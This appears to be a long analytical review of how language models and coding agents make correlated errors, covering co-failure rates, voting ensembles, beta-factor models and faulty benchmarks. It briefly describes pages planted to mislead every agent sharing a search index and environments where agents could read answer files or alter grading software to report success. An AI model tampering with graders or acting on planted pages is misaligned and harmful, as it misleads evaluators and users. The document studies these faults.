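As models become more accurate, the kinds of questions they get wrong also change. They solve the easy ones, so more of their remaining errors are on questions that are hard, misleading or mislabelled. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions on a four-option test, and two models make errors independently, choosing evenly among the wrong options. If both models are actually right 60% of the time, they give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If both are actually right 90% of the time, they give the same answer on 68% of such questions.

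Wrong answer keys alone could produce the 60% on HELM only if about one key in ten were wrong. They matter less on Hugging Face, where average accuracy was only about 46%, so most errors were real.

Kim and colleagues also report how often two models give the same wrong answer among all questions that at least one of them fails. On Hugging Face, this share was about two percentage points higher than usual both when the two models were well above average in accuracy and when they were well below it, so it depended on similar accuracy rather than high accuracy. On HELM, the share still rose with accuracy. But this kind of measure tends to fall as errors become rarer, so it can stay flat even when the models' errors are becoming more dependent.

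Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The questions models still get wrong probably account for part of the rise in similarity, and for more of it as a benchmark approaches saturation. A convincing test on the strongest current models would need hard questions with carefully checked answers.

### Open-ended answers

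Many requests, such as writing a slogan, have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 such requests and collected 50 responses per model to each. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared these on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Within a single model, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two versions of Qwen produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

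In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They describe the responses as falling into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original paper has no suitable baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but responses to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody collected human responses for comparison.

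Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time request with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. These results contradict the description of two groups but confirm that one idea dominates across developers. Time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried. Since these requests have no wrong answers, the results are weak evidence about whether models make the same errors.

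### When every model fails

The co-failure rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers. Voting does this, and so does a router, a program that chooses which model should handle a task. If every model is wrong, neither can return a correct answer. Chen points out that the accuracy of such a method is therefore at most 1 minus the co-failure rate, so it can beat the best model by at most that model's error rate minus the co-failure rate. The limit doesn't apply to a method that writes a new answer after reading the models' answers.

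An average pairwise correlation can badly understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose 5% of tasks defeat every model, and on the rest each model fails independently 20% of the time. Each model then fails on 24% of tasks, and any two have an error correlation of only 0.17. A beta distribution of difficulty with the same error rate and correlation predicts that ten models all fail on 0.17% of tasks, but they actually all fail on 5%. The impossible tasks are hard to identify from pairs of models, because two models often fail together on ordinary tasks too. Chen proves that, for a standard statistical model with normally distributed difficulty, the understatement grows without limit as the number of models grows.

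Chen tried to measure how alike errors are across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main evidence was a co-failure rate on MATH-500 about 2.5 times what the pairwise correlations predicted, but that rate fell to zero when the grading was later corrected. On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 13, and the grading of those failures also needs to be checked.

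Better evidence comes from 63 difficult programming problems that Chen gave to 18 models. All 18 failed the same five problems (7.9%), about three times the predicted rate. Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution, but there could still be grading faults, because a problem may have several valid outputs while its tests accept only one. The best model solved 82.5% of the problems, so selecting among the 18 models' answers could have added at most 9.6 percentage points.

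The ten science questions that all of Chen's models failed when given no answer options are less conclusive, because the count depends on how the answers were judged. Five models acted as judges, and the majority decided whether an answer was correct. The count would be 19 if every judge had to approve a correct answer, and three if one judge's approval were enough.

### Fifty-five tasks that defeat nineteen agents

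Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 coding agents that had each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 14 models with eight harnesses and solved between 15% and 79% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, the chance of all 19 failing a given task would have been about two in 100 million. But all 19 failed 55 of the tasks (11%), which is more than half of the about 104 tasks that the best agent failed.

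Twelve of the 55 need a change of at most ten lines in a single file. The best-performing agents found the right file in all twelve, but in ten they misjudged where or how to fix the problem. In one example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution every time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent tried to stop the doubling in the code for displaying figures, but the official fix was three lines in the code for saving them.

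Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute most of these failures to weak reasoning about how the parts of a program fit together. The benchmark may partly explain others. In one Django task, for example, the agent used the fix suggested in the issue, but the official solution was a redesign.

Changing the harness made little difference. Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses both succeeded or both failed on 93% of tasks. Independent agents with the same success rates, about 79% and 78%, would match on 67%. That gives a κ of about 0.8, similar to the error correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 that other researchers found between repeated runs of a single coding agent. Agents with the same harness but different models matched on 47% to 88% of tasks. Part of that range reflects differences in ability, because a strong and a weak agent can't match on every task. Each agent made only one attempt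 per task, so agents might have solved some of the 55 tasks on a retry.

### Why models make the same errors

Models from different developers learn from many of the same web pages and may pick up the same mistakes. Some also learn from text that other models wrote, which can pass errors on directly. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and machine-written text as possible explanations for their results, but developers publish too little about their training to separate the two. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which excludes most pairs where one model was derived from the other, but one company may still have trained on another's outputs.

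Architecture seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They also found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. This could be because these models had similar post-training, or because they are more confident, since greater confidence raises CAPA by itself.

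Models can agree on a wrong answer without any common training if one wrong option is especially attractive. Suppose 70% of the models that fail a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% a third. Two unrelated models that both fail then match 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), compared with 33% if they picked among the three at random. Human answers could help separate the explanations, because if people who fail a question choose the same wrong option, the question itself is a likely cause. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues made that comparison. But attractive options can't explain every shared error, since coding agents from several vendors wrote the same geometric bug without being given any options.

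Wrong answer keys are the easiest of these explanations to test. They distort only the measurement, whereas models that share a misconception will also fail together in real use. None of these studies varied data, post-training or architecture while keeping the other two fixed, so they cannot separate the effects of the three.

### A correlation of 0.08

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, give a much lower value. They report 3.4 errors per million steps for a system that splits work into small steps and has several models vote on each. They put the error correlation at about 0.4 for attempts by one model and 0.08 for models from different families. Other measurements of the correlation between different models are three to six times as high as 0.08.

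| Models and questions | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | about 0.40 |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | about 0.45 |
| Chen, 15 models on MMLU-Pro | 0.38 |
| Chen, 18 models on programming problems | 0.27 |
| Chen, 52 models on multiple-choice science questions | 0.25 |
| Patel and colleagues, model families | 0.08, with no data given |

Patel and colleagues present the 0.08 as a finding, but they give no sample size, method or data for it, so it should count as an assumption. The error rates don't support it either, because the paper's appendix says they follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. For 13 models that each fail 5% of the time, that formula gives about 1.0 error per million. The paper reports 3.4, which is the target that defines "Six Sigma" quality in manufacturing.

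The paper also contains a formula for correlated errors. If each model fails with probability p, the error rate of the vote is at most

(1 − ρ) × (error rate under independence) + ρp.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, this limit is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Patel and colleagues conclude from the formula that their system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they solved it incorrectly. For 13 models, the formula guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

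## When does a team of different models beat its best member?

Published results on mixed teams seem to conflict. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports that a vote of four different models solved 70% of the problems in a mathematics contest, while a vote of 32 attempts by one of them solved 43.3%. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two varied agents did better than 16 identical ones. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored six points below the best of them, and in Kim's audit only about a tenth of three-model votes beat their best member.

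These findings can all be right because the studies compare mixed teams with different baselines. The studies also differ in how unequal the team members are, how easily wrong answers coincide, and how much computation the team and the baseline each get.

### The choice of baseline

The Colombian test had 305 questions with four options each. The 15 models averaged 74.6% correct, ranging from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and outscored 11 of the models, but it scored well below the best one.

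At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 independent random guesses would include the right option on 98.7% of four-option questions. The researchers also conclude that no method can recover these answers without supervision, but the only method they report is an equal vote of all 15 models. A smaller team of the strongest models might have done better.

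Yang and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3%, while two agents with different models and different personas averaged 67.7%. The 65.3% is an average over three teams, one for each model, so a mixed team can beat it without beating the team that uses only the strongest model.

When two agents disagree, a vote between them has no majority. If a coin toss or a fixed order settles the tie, the vote is never more accurate than the better agent. The advantage of the two varied agents must therefore come from something other than voting, such as better prompts or a stronger pair of models.

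The 43.3% in Liu's contest result is the score of Qwen3-235B, whose teammates were DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised the team's accuracy from 70% to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Much of the team's lead over Qwen may therefore come from having members stronger than Qwen.

In a fairer comparison, Liu averaged the results of four same-model teams, one for each model, and the mixed team still led by 12.5 points. If the mixed team again scored 70%, the same-model teams averaged 57.5%. Four attempts by Qwen scored only 36.7%, so the other three teams averaged about 64%. The best of them was therefore at most six points behind the mixed team, or less than two of the contest's 30 problems, and may have been ahead. The models were about equally strong on the following year's contest, which also had 30 problems, and on a set of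 graduate-level science questions. On those tests, the mixed teams' advantage over the average same-model team was much smaller, between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

Voting looks less effective when it is compared directly with the best member. *From Small to Large* (2026) makes this comparison for 12 models on medical questions, and Ali makes it for pairs of open-weight models.

| Team and questions | Vote | Best member |
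|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Liu's four models, programming | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| 12 models, medical questions | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| The best four of those 12, picked in hindsight | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Ali's two strongest models, science questions | 70.5% | 69.0% |

Liu argues that voting is useful because developers rarely know beforehand which model is best. But if one model is far ahead, developers can identify it by testing the models on a modest set of labelled tasks. The 305 legal questions were enough to separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from each of the other 14 models. If the models are too close to rank, picking the wrong one lowers performance only slightly.

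### When a third vote helps

Suppose models X and Y answer 100 questions with two options each. Both are right on 70 questions, only X is right on 10, only Y is right on 8, and both are wrong on 12. X is the best member, with 80%. A third model's vote matters only on the 18 questions where X and Y disagree, because they agree on the other 82 and outvote it. The table shows how many questions in each group three candidates for the third model get right. All three candidates are less accurate than both X and Y.

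| Questions | Number | A different model | A near-copy of Y | A random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both right | 70 | 50 | 68 | 35 |
| Only X right | 10 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Only Y right | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Accuracy of the third model | | 65% | 76% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the three-model vote | | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The different model raises the vote to 84%, four points above X, although it is much less accurate than X or Y. The near-copy of Y is more accurate, but it repeats Y's mistakes, so the two outvote X on nine of the ten questions that only X gets right. The guesser's errors are unrelated to the other models' errors, but it also brings the vote below X because it is right on only half of the 18 disputed questions. The vote beats X only if the third model is right on more than ten of them.

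Weak members do less damage when questions are open-ended. If wrong answers never match and X's answer wins every three-way tie, Y and the third model can outvote X only when both are right. A model that is right on the same 50 questions as the guesser would then raise the vote's accuracy to 84%, instead of lowering it to 79%. This may be one reason mixed teams look better on contest mathematics, where the answers are numbers, than on the four-option legal questions, where failing models usually chose the same wrong option.

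### Rescues, damage and the accuracy gap

Ali turned this kind of bookkeeping into a formula for two models that each answer every question many times. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, where it could rescue the team. Let d be the share that only the stronger model gets right, where the weaker one could do damage. The difference between the two accuracies, Δ, is exactly d − r, so d = r + Δ. Every point of accuracy gap therefore adds a point of possible damage. The gain over the stronger model is approximately

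αr − γ(r + Δ),

where α is the share of possible rescues that succeed and γ is the share of possible damage that occurs. The exact formula has two more terms, for questions that both models get right or both get wrong, but they were small in practice.

Ali measured α and γ with ten models of 20 to 31 billion parameters that each answered 3,000 science questions 24 times. When the weaker model had 40% of the vote, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165. At those rates, the weaker model helps only if the accuracy gap is at most about r.

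In the example from the section on measuring overlap, only agent A solves 15% of the tasks and only agent B solves 10%, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.338 × 10 − 0.165 × 15, or about 0.9 points, from adding B to A. Agent C solves nothing that A misses and is 45 points less accurate, so the predicted loss from adding C to A is about 7.4 points.

At this 40% weighting, 20 of the 45 possible pairs gained on the 3,000 questions, by at most 2.7 points. On 198 graduate-level science questions, only 11 pairs gained. On 98 digital-forensics questions, which the models investigated as agents, seven pairs gained and the average pair lost 3.5 points. Pairs did worse there because accuracy gaps were large and rescues were rare.

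Giving the weaker model less weight can reduce the harm from including it. On the forensics questions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 31.1% and Gemma-4-31B scored 22.4%. With 40% of the vote for Gemma, the pair did half a point worse than Qwen alone. When Gemma's weight was a twelfth to a sixth of Qwen's, enough to break ties but little else, the pair did 1.5 points better. But that gain comes from only two questions, and for 35 of the 45 pairs, no weight above zero helped.

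With α and γ fixed at the values from the large question set, the formula ranked the pairs well on forensics (a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual gains) and less well on the graduate-level questions (0.51). Developers who already have repeated answers to labelled questions don't need the formula, because they can measure the gain directly. On the large set, doing this with two answers per question ranked the pairs better than the formula did with all 24. The formula is most useful when each model has answered only once.

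A team can gain a lot from voting and still be less accurate than a single stronger model. The trio that gained most on the large set consisted of the three least accurate models. Their vote scored about 53%, 3.7 points higher than their best member, but Gemma-4-31B scored 69.0% alone.

### A formula for agreement

Liu's formula applies to teams of any size in which each model answers once. Its inputs are the members' average accuracy a, the average correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a wrong answer is the one other failing models also tend to give.

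Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between attempts by one model, 0.52 between three models of the Qwen family and 0.47 between models of different families. The drop from 0.52 to 0.47 is weak evidence that mixing developers reduces correlation, because on three of the five benchmarks, models from different families were slightly more correlated than the Qwen models were with each other.

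Liu's formula assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, as in the earlier beta-binomial model, and calculates how often the right answer gets the most votes. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of questions, and each question has one common wrong answer that makes up half of each model's errors. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right on 72.8% of questions with ρ = 0.68 and on 75.2% with ρ = 0.47. The formula gives 77.5% and 82.3% because it counts every tie that includes the right answer as a success.

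This generous treatment of ties may help explain why the formula's predictions were too high on all seven benchmarks. The average miss was 2.8 points, and the two largest were 5.6 and 9.8 points, on the two 30-problem contests. Liu attributes the misses to small samples and a simplified model of difficulty.

The formula also gives a floor, the share of questions on which all M members agree on the same wrong answer:

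s^M × (co-failure rate).

When all the models give the same wrong answer, no method based on agreement can detect the error. With a = 0.7, ρ = 0.47 and s = 0.5, four models all fail on 11.4% of questions but give the same wrong answer on 0.7%. This floor rises to 7.5% if s is 0.9. Liu measured a floor of zero on both contests, 3.0% on the graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice format makes wrong answers coincide. The floor was 4.0% on a larger set of olympiad problems, although Liu describes it as near zero in mathematics.

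Some shared errors were real. In one, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. But on two of the six science questions where all four were marked wrong, their answers were correct and differed from the key only in format.

The grading may have a wider problem. Liu's four models together scored only 36.9% on the 198 science questions, while Ali's much smaller models scored between 53.5% and 88.1% on the same set. If the format or the grading caused right answers to be marked wrong, it also inflated the error correlation.

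### Counting channels without labels

Yang and colleagues propose an effective number, K*, that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An embedding model converts each agent's full output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and K* is the Vendi score of these lists, computed using cosine similarity. For two outputs, K* is 1.22 if their similarity is 0.9 and 1.75 if it is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues report that K* rises with accuracy, but their results on ARC, a set of school science questions, show that the two are only loosely related.

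| Agents voting on ARC | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different personas and models | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised K* more than three times as much as different models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while different models raised it by 2.5. K* reflects any difference in meaning, including differences that don't affect which questions an agent gets wrong.

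The theory behind K* is about a related quantity, K, the true number of independent sources of evidence. Yang and colleagues call these sources effective channels. They assume that a set of independent pieces of evidence determines the answer, and that each channel reveals each piece with the same probability α, regardless of what other channels reveal. The uncertainty remaining after K channels is then at most (1 − α)^K of the original. With α = 0.3, four channels leave at most about 24% of the original uncertainty.

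These assumptions rule out shared failure, because under them every piece of evidence is equally easy to find and no misconception affects several channels. The theory also doesn't show that K* measures K. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are idealised and that K* captures variety in meaning rather than information relevant to the task.

Another of their experiments shows that varied prompts can help for reasons unrelated to diversity. On multiple-choice logic questions, two identical GPT-5 mini agents scored 0%, while two with varied prompts scored 35.7%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the identical agents were probably not giving answers in a readable form.

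### Mixing models on an equal budget

A mixed team can remove the co-failure limit by having another model write a new answer from its members' answers instead of taking a vote. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, with each agent reading all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. A system made only of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. All these models are now obsolete. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because it compares many calls to several models with a single model's answer.

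*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tests Self-MoA, which combines several outputs from the single best model instead of outputs from different models. Self-MoA outperformed mixed teams on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the mixed models varied in quality. The paper describes a trade-off in which adding a weaker model's output increases diversity but lowers the average quality of the combined outputs. It also identifies situations in which mixing models can still help.

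In *From Small to Large*, taking a vote among all 12 models cost 10.2 times as much as using the best one and was slightly less accurate. The best four-model team gained 1.1 points over the best single model at 3.1 times the cost, but a developer would have had to know in advance which four to pick. The paper recommends using a router to pick one model per question, or getting a second answer only when the first seems uncertain. Liu tested a similar approach, querying two models first and all four only when the two answers differed. On MATH-500, this matched the full team's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem.

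### Choosing the members

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, for two-option questions, the best team of five models is the five most accurate if the models' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may add more to the team than a stronger one.

Their method builds the team one model at a time. At each step it adds the model whose answers remove the most remaining uncertainty about the right answer, measured in bits of mutual information. If errors are equally likely whichever option is right, the gain from adding model j to a team S is

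I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S),

where Y is the right answer, X stands for the models' answers and E for their errors. The formula rewards accuracy and subtracts the overlap between the new model's answers and the team's. It then adds back the information that the team's errors carry about the new model's errors, because a known pattern of errors helps in working out the right answer.

For example, an answer from a model with 80% accuracy provides 0.28 bits of information. A second such model with independent errors adds 0.28 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.18 bits. An exact copy of the first adds 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0 bits.

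Turkmen and colleagues tested the method with 12 older models on medical exam questions converted to true-or-false form. In one run, it picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while ranking by accuracy selected four OpenAI models in a row. On questions not used for selection, teams of five chosen by the method had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A rival method that only penalised overlap picked Llama-3.1-8B second, despite its 66% accuracy, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

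GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9% in the run for which the paper lists accuracies. The team of the five most accurate models therefore gained almost nothing over its best member, and the better-chosen team of five gained about half a percentage point while using five times as many calls.

These teams also replace the ordinary vote with a lookup. For each pattern of answers, the system picks the option that was usually right in a labelled sample. The number of patterns doubles with each added model, so the sample soon becomes too small. On general-knowledge questions, 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, but the sample had only 8,000 questions. The average error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all 13.

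Even with unlimited data, correlated errors leave a minimum error rate. If all models have the same accuracy and every pair is equally correlated, the error rate of an unlimited number of them, combined optimally, is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between hidden scores that determine each model's errors. With 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured on the medical questions, the minimum is 12.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.4, near the lower end of what they found between model families, would reduce it to 9.2%.

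## How do shared tools, documents and environments make every attempt fail at once?

Models from different developers often read the same web page, call the same search service and face the same tests. If one of these is faulty, every attempt can fail, whichever model made it. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that back each other up but share one pipe connection. If solids plug the connection, both fail.

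They divide the shared cause into a root cause, here the solids, and a coupling factor, here the shared connection. For agents, the root cause might be a wrong entry in a search index, and the coupling factor might be that every attempt queries that index. A developer can correct the entry, which would help even a single agent, or give the attempts different indexes, which helps only if there are several attempts.

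### The beta-factor model

The most common way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure probability p into two parts. The common part, βp, strikes all copies at once, and the rest, (1 − β)p, strikes each copy independently. β is therefore the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. The probability that all N copies fail is about

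βp + [(1 − β)p]^N.

Suppose an attempt fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures come from a shared fault, so p = 0.1 and β = 0.1. A second attempt cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 10% to 1.8%. A third cuts it to 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, compared with 0.1% under independence. Further attempts cannot bring it below 1%.

The error correlation between two such attempts is only about 0.09, and the three attempts are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones by the Kish formula. Yet all three fail together almost eleven times as often as independent attempts would.

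Voting doesn't remove shared faults either. In this example, a majority of three attempts is wrong about 3.3% of the time, and one percentage point of that comes from the same shared fault. Rausand and Lundteigen show that the term for shared faults is the same whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three.

Engineers often estimate β with checklists that cover factors such as separation, procedures and training. A 1987 checklist gives values from about 0.1% to 30%, and the safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors. These ranges rest largely on expert judgment about physical equipment, so developers would have to estimate β for agents from their own logs.

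The model assumes that a common cause always makes every copy fail. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, still considers the model useful when data are scarce or a simple approach is enough, but the NRC's own risk models use "alpha factors". For a group of three components, these are the shares of failure events in which exactly one, two or three components fail.

Suppose a developer logs 100 failure events in batches of three attempts. Ninety events hit one attempt, six hit two and four hit all three, for a total of 114 failed attempts. Of these, 24 (21%) shared their cause with another attempt, but only 12 (11%) came from events that hit all three. Setting β to 21% instead of 11% would double the estimated floor. Events that hit only some of the attempts are common with agents. For example, a shared memory limit may stop only the attempts that load a whole dataset at once.

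How long the fault lasts also matters. If an overloaded server ruins 1% of batches, retrying them an hour later will probably work, but if 1% of tasks have a wrong test, every retry of those tasks will fail.

### Many readers of one page

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain the effect of shared information. Condorcet's theorem requires jurors' votes to be independent given the truth. Dietrich and List argue that this could hold if every juror had separate evidence, such as a different view of the crime scene. In a real trial, however, all jurors hear the same evidence. The truth influences their votes through that evidence, so the votes are independent only given the evidence.

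Evidence can mislead even an ideal observer, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List call the best possible reading of the evidence the "ideal" vote, and assume that each juror reaches it with a probability above one half. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal vote, so its probability of being right converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In most earlier models of dependent jurors, such as those with opinion leaders, a large enough jury was still almost certain to be right if the votes weren't too highly correlated, but shared evidence lowers the limit itself.

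Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading and M the probability that the majority reads it correctly. The majority is then right with probability

qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

The second term covers the lucky case in which the majority misreads misleading evidence.

The same model applies to agents that answer a yes-or-no question from a retrieved page. Suppose a page points to the right answer 90% of the time. The table compares agents that all read one page with agents that each read a different page, assuming errors on different pages are independent.

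| Number of agents voting | Same page, each reads it correctly 80% of the time | Same page, each reads it correctly 95% of the time | Different pages, each reads its own correctly 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 86% | 74% |
| 3 | 82% | 89% | 83% |
| 11 | 89% | 90% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Replacing the agents' model with a better one moves them from the first column to the second. They reach the 90% ceiling sooner but can't pass it, because a model that reads a misleading page better is more likely to accept its wrong answer. Mixing models doesn't raise the ceiling either. Different models may make different reading mistakes, which a vote can correct, but a vote can't correct an error in the page they all read.

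Sharing a page hurts more as models get better at reading. Giving three agents separate pages adds only about 1.6 percentage points when they read with 80% accuracy, but about 5.2 points when they read with 95% accuracy.

A different model can help if it learned the right answer in training, because the page is then not its only evidence. This is plausible for a well-known historical date, but not for a product's current price or a company's unpublished policy.

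If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence is misleading 10% of the time in either case, even a unanimous guilty verdict makes guilt at most 90% likely, however large the jury, so no vote can justify conviction if the standard is 95%.

A planted page is more dangerous than an accidental error because the attacker chooses the question. The 90% in the example is an average over many questions, but a page written to mislead on one question can do so every time. If all attempts use one search index, the attacker has to get the page into only that index.

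Shared evidence may also help explain why Ji's panel of agents kept getting the same items wrong whatever roles they played. But those agents shared a model too, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed.

### Broken tools and environments

A broken tool can make many attempts fail before anyone notices. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system in which agents carry out machine-learning research in repeated rounds. In one run of 30 rounds, eleven in a row failed because the evaluation program couldn't process an enlarged batch of data within its 600-second limit. The failures continued until a person intervened. If the eleven failures had fallen at random among the 30 rounds, the chance of all of them being consecutive would have been about one in 2.7 million. These rounds ran in sequence, but parallel attempts that sent the same batch to that evaluator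 would have hit the same limit.

Environments can break even when their builders test them thoroughly. Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found faults in 28 of the tasks, some of which had more than one kind.

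| Fault | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 | A test requires something the instructions don't mention |
| Something outside the benchmark changed | 12 | A software package, web page or public interface |
| The environment or its limits prevent a valid solution | 8 | The reference solution reaches the memory limit |

In its release notes for the repaired version, Terminal-Bench (2026) counts nine tasks affected by outside changes instead of 12. It explains that the developers had kept the contents of the containers, the isolated systems in which agents work, constant, but the tasks also used the internet. When a web page or package changes, every later attempt gets the new version, whichever model is running. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, lists similar problems, including deleted packages, containers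 that no longer build and file paths that work on only one machine.

Resource limits can affect results without breaking a task completely. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were six percentage points higher under the most generous resource setup than under the least generous, a bigger difference than the gap between many neighbouring agents on public rankings. Terminal-Bench's developers later ran tasks with ample spare resources to find limits that wouldn't affect scores. Version 4.0, which uses these limits, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, although the developers also repaired some tasks and dropped others that had become too easy.

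### Specifications and tests that fail everyone

If the instructions leave out a requirement, every agent has to guess it. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software for customers, includes a task with an undisclosed requirement that made both Anthropic models tested fail. A junior engineer solved the task, but may have guessed differently or had clearer instructions. The ambiguity about comparing angles in the missile-defence experiment similarly led to errors in several programs written by one model.

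A database task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how hard such faults can be to identify. According to Buchanan and colleagues, its tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. The release notes describe a different fault: the tests were written for one dialect of SQL, while the instructions specified another. The task may have had both faults, and either could make a sound solution fail.

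On five tasks, agents succeeded in at most 15% of attempts until repairs, mostly to the tests, raised the rate to more than 50%. The tests had often rejected valid solutions. These five tasks make up 5.6% of the benchmark but account for nearly two thirds of the total change in success rates on the 28 repaired tasks.

The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness Claude Code by 12 percentage points, while the two weakest of the 19 agents tested scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the weakest agents would probably have failed many of them anyway. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958). A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is sound, because a fault can lower every agent's score without changing their order.

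Faults in shared grading code can affect many tasks as well as many attempts. Buchanan and colleagues audited 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Two bugs in grading programs affected 13 of the tasks. One program ran the agent's solution twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

Tests can also wrongly accept every attempt. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* describes containers in which agents could read the answer file, and others in which an agent could alter the grading software so that it always reported success. Such faults raise measured coverage and are harder to notice than faults that lower it, because the scores look plausible and the reference solution still passes.

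If a test rejects all valid solutions, running more attempts wastes money. If it accepts everything, the search stops after the first attempt, even if a later one would have been right.

### Finding the common cause

When all attempts fail, the task may be broken or too hard. After the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, every task was solved by at least one agent, which suggests that faults had caused many of the earlier universal failures. By contrast, *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports that the reference solution passed in nine audited environments where every agent had failed, so those environments were at least solvable.

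Running the reference solution is an easy first check. Buchanan and colleagues found that it exposed all the faults caused by outside changes, which language models reviewing the tasks often classified inconsistently. But it can't show whether the tests accept other valid solutions. In a random sample of 20 *ProbeAgent* environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, such as spacing that the test required but the instructions hadn't specified. A reference solution with the right spacing would pass such a test, while correct answers from every agent might fail.

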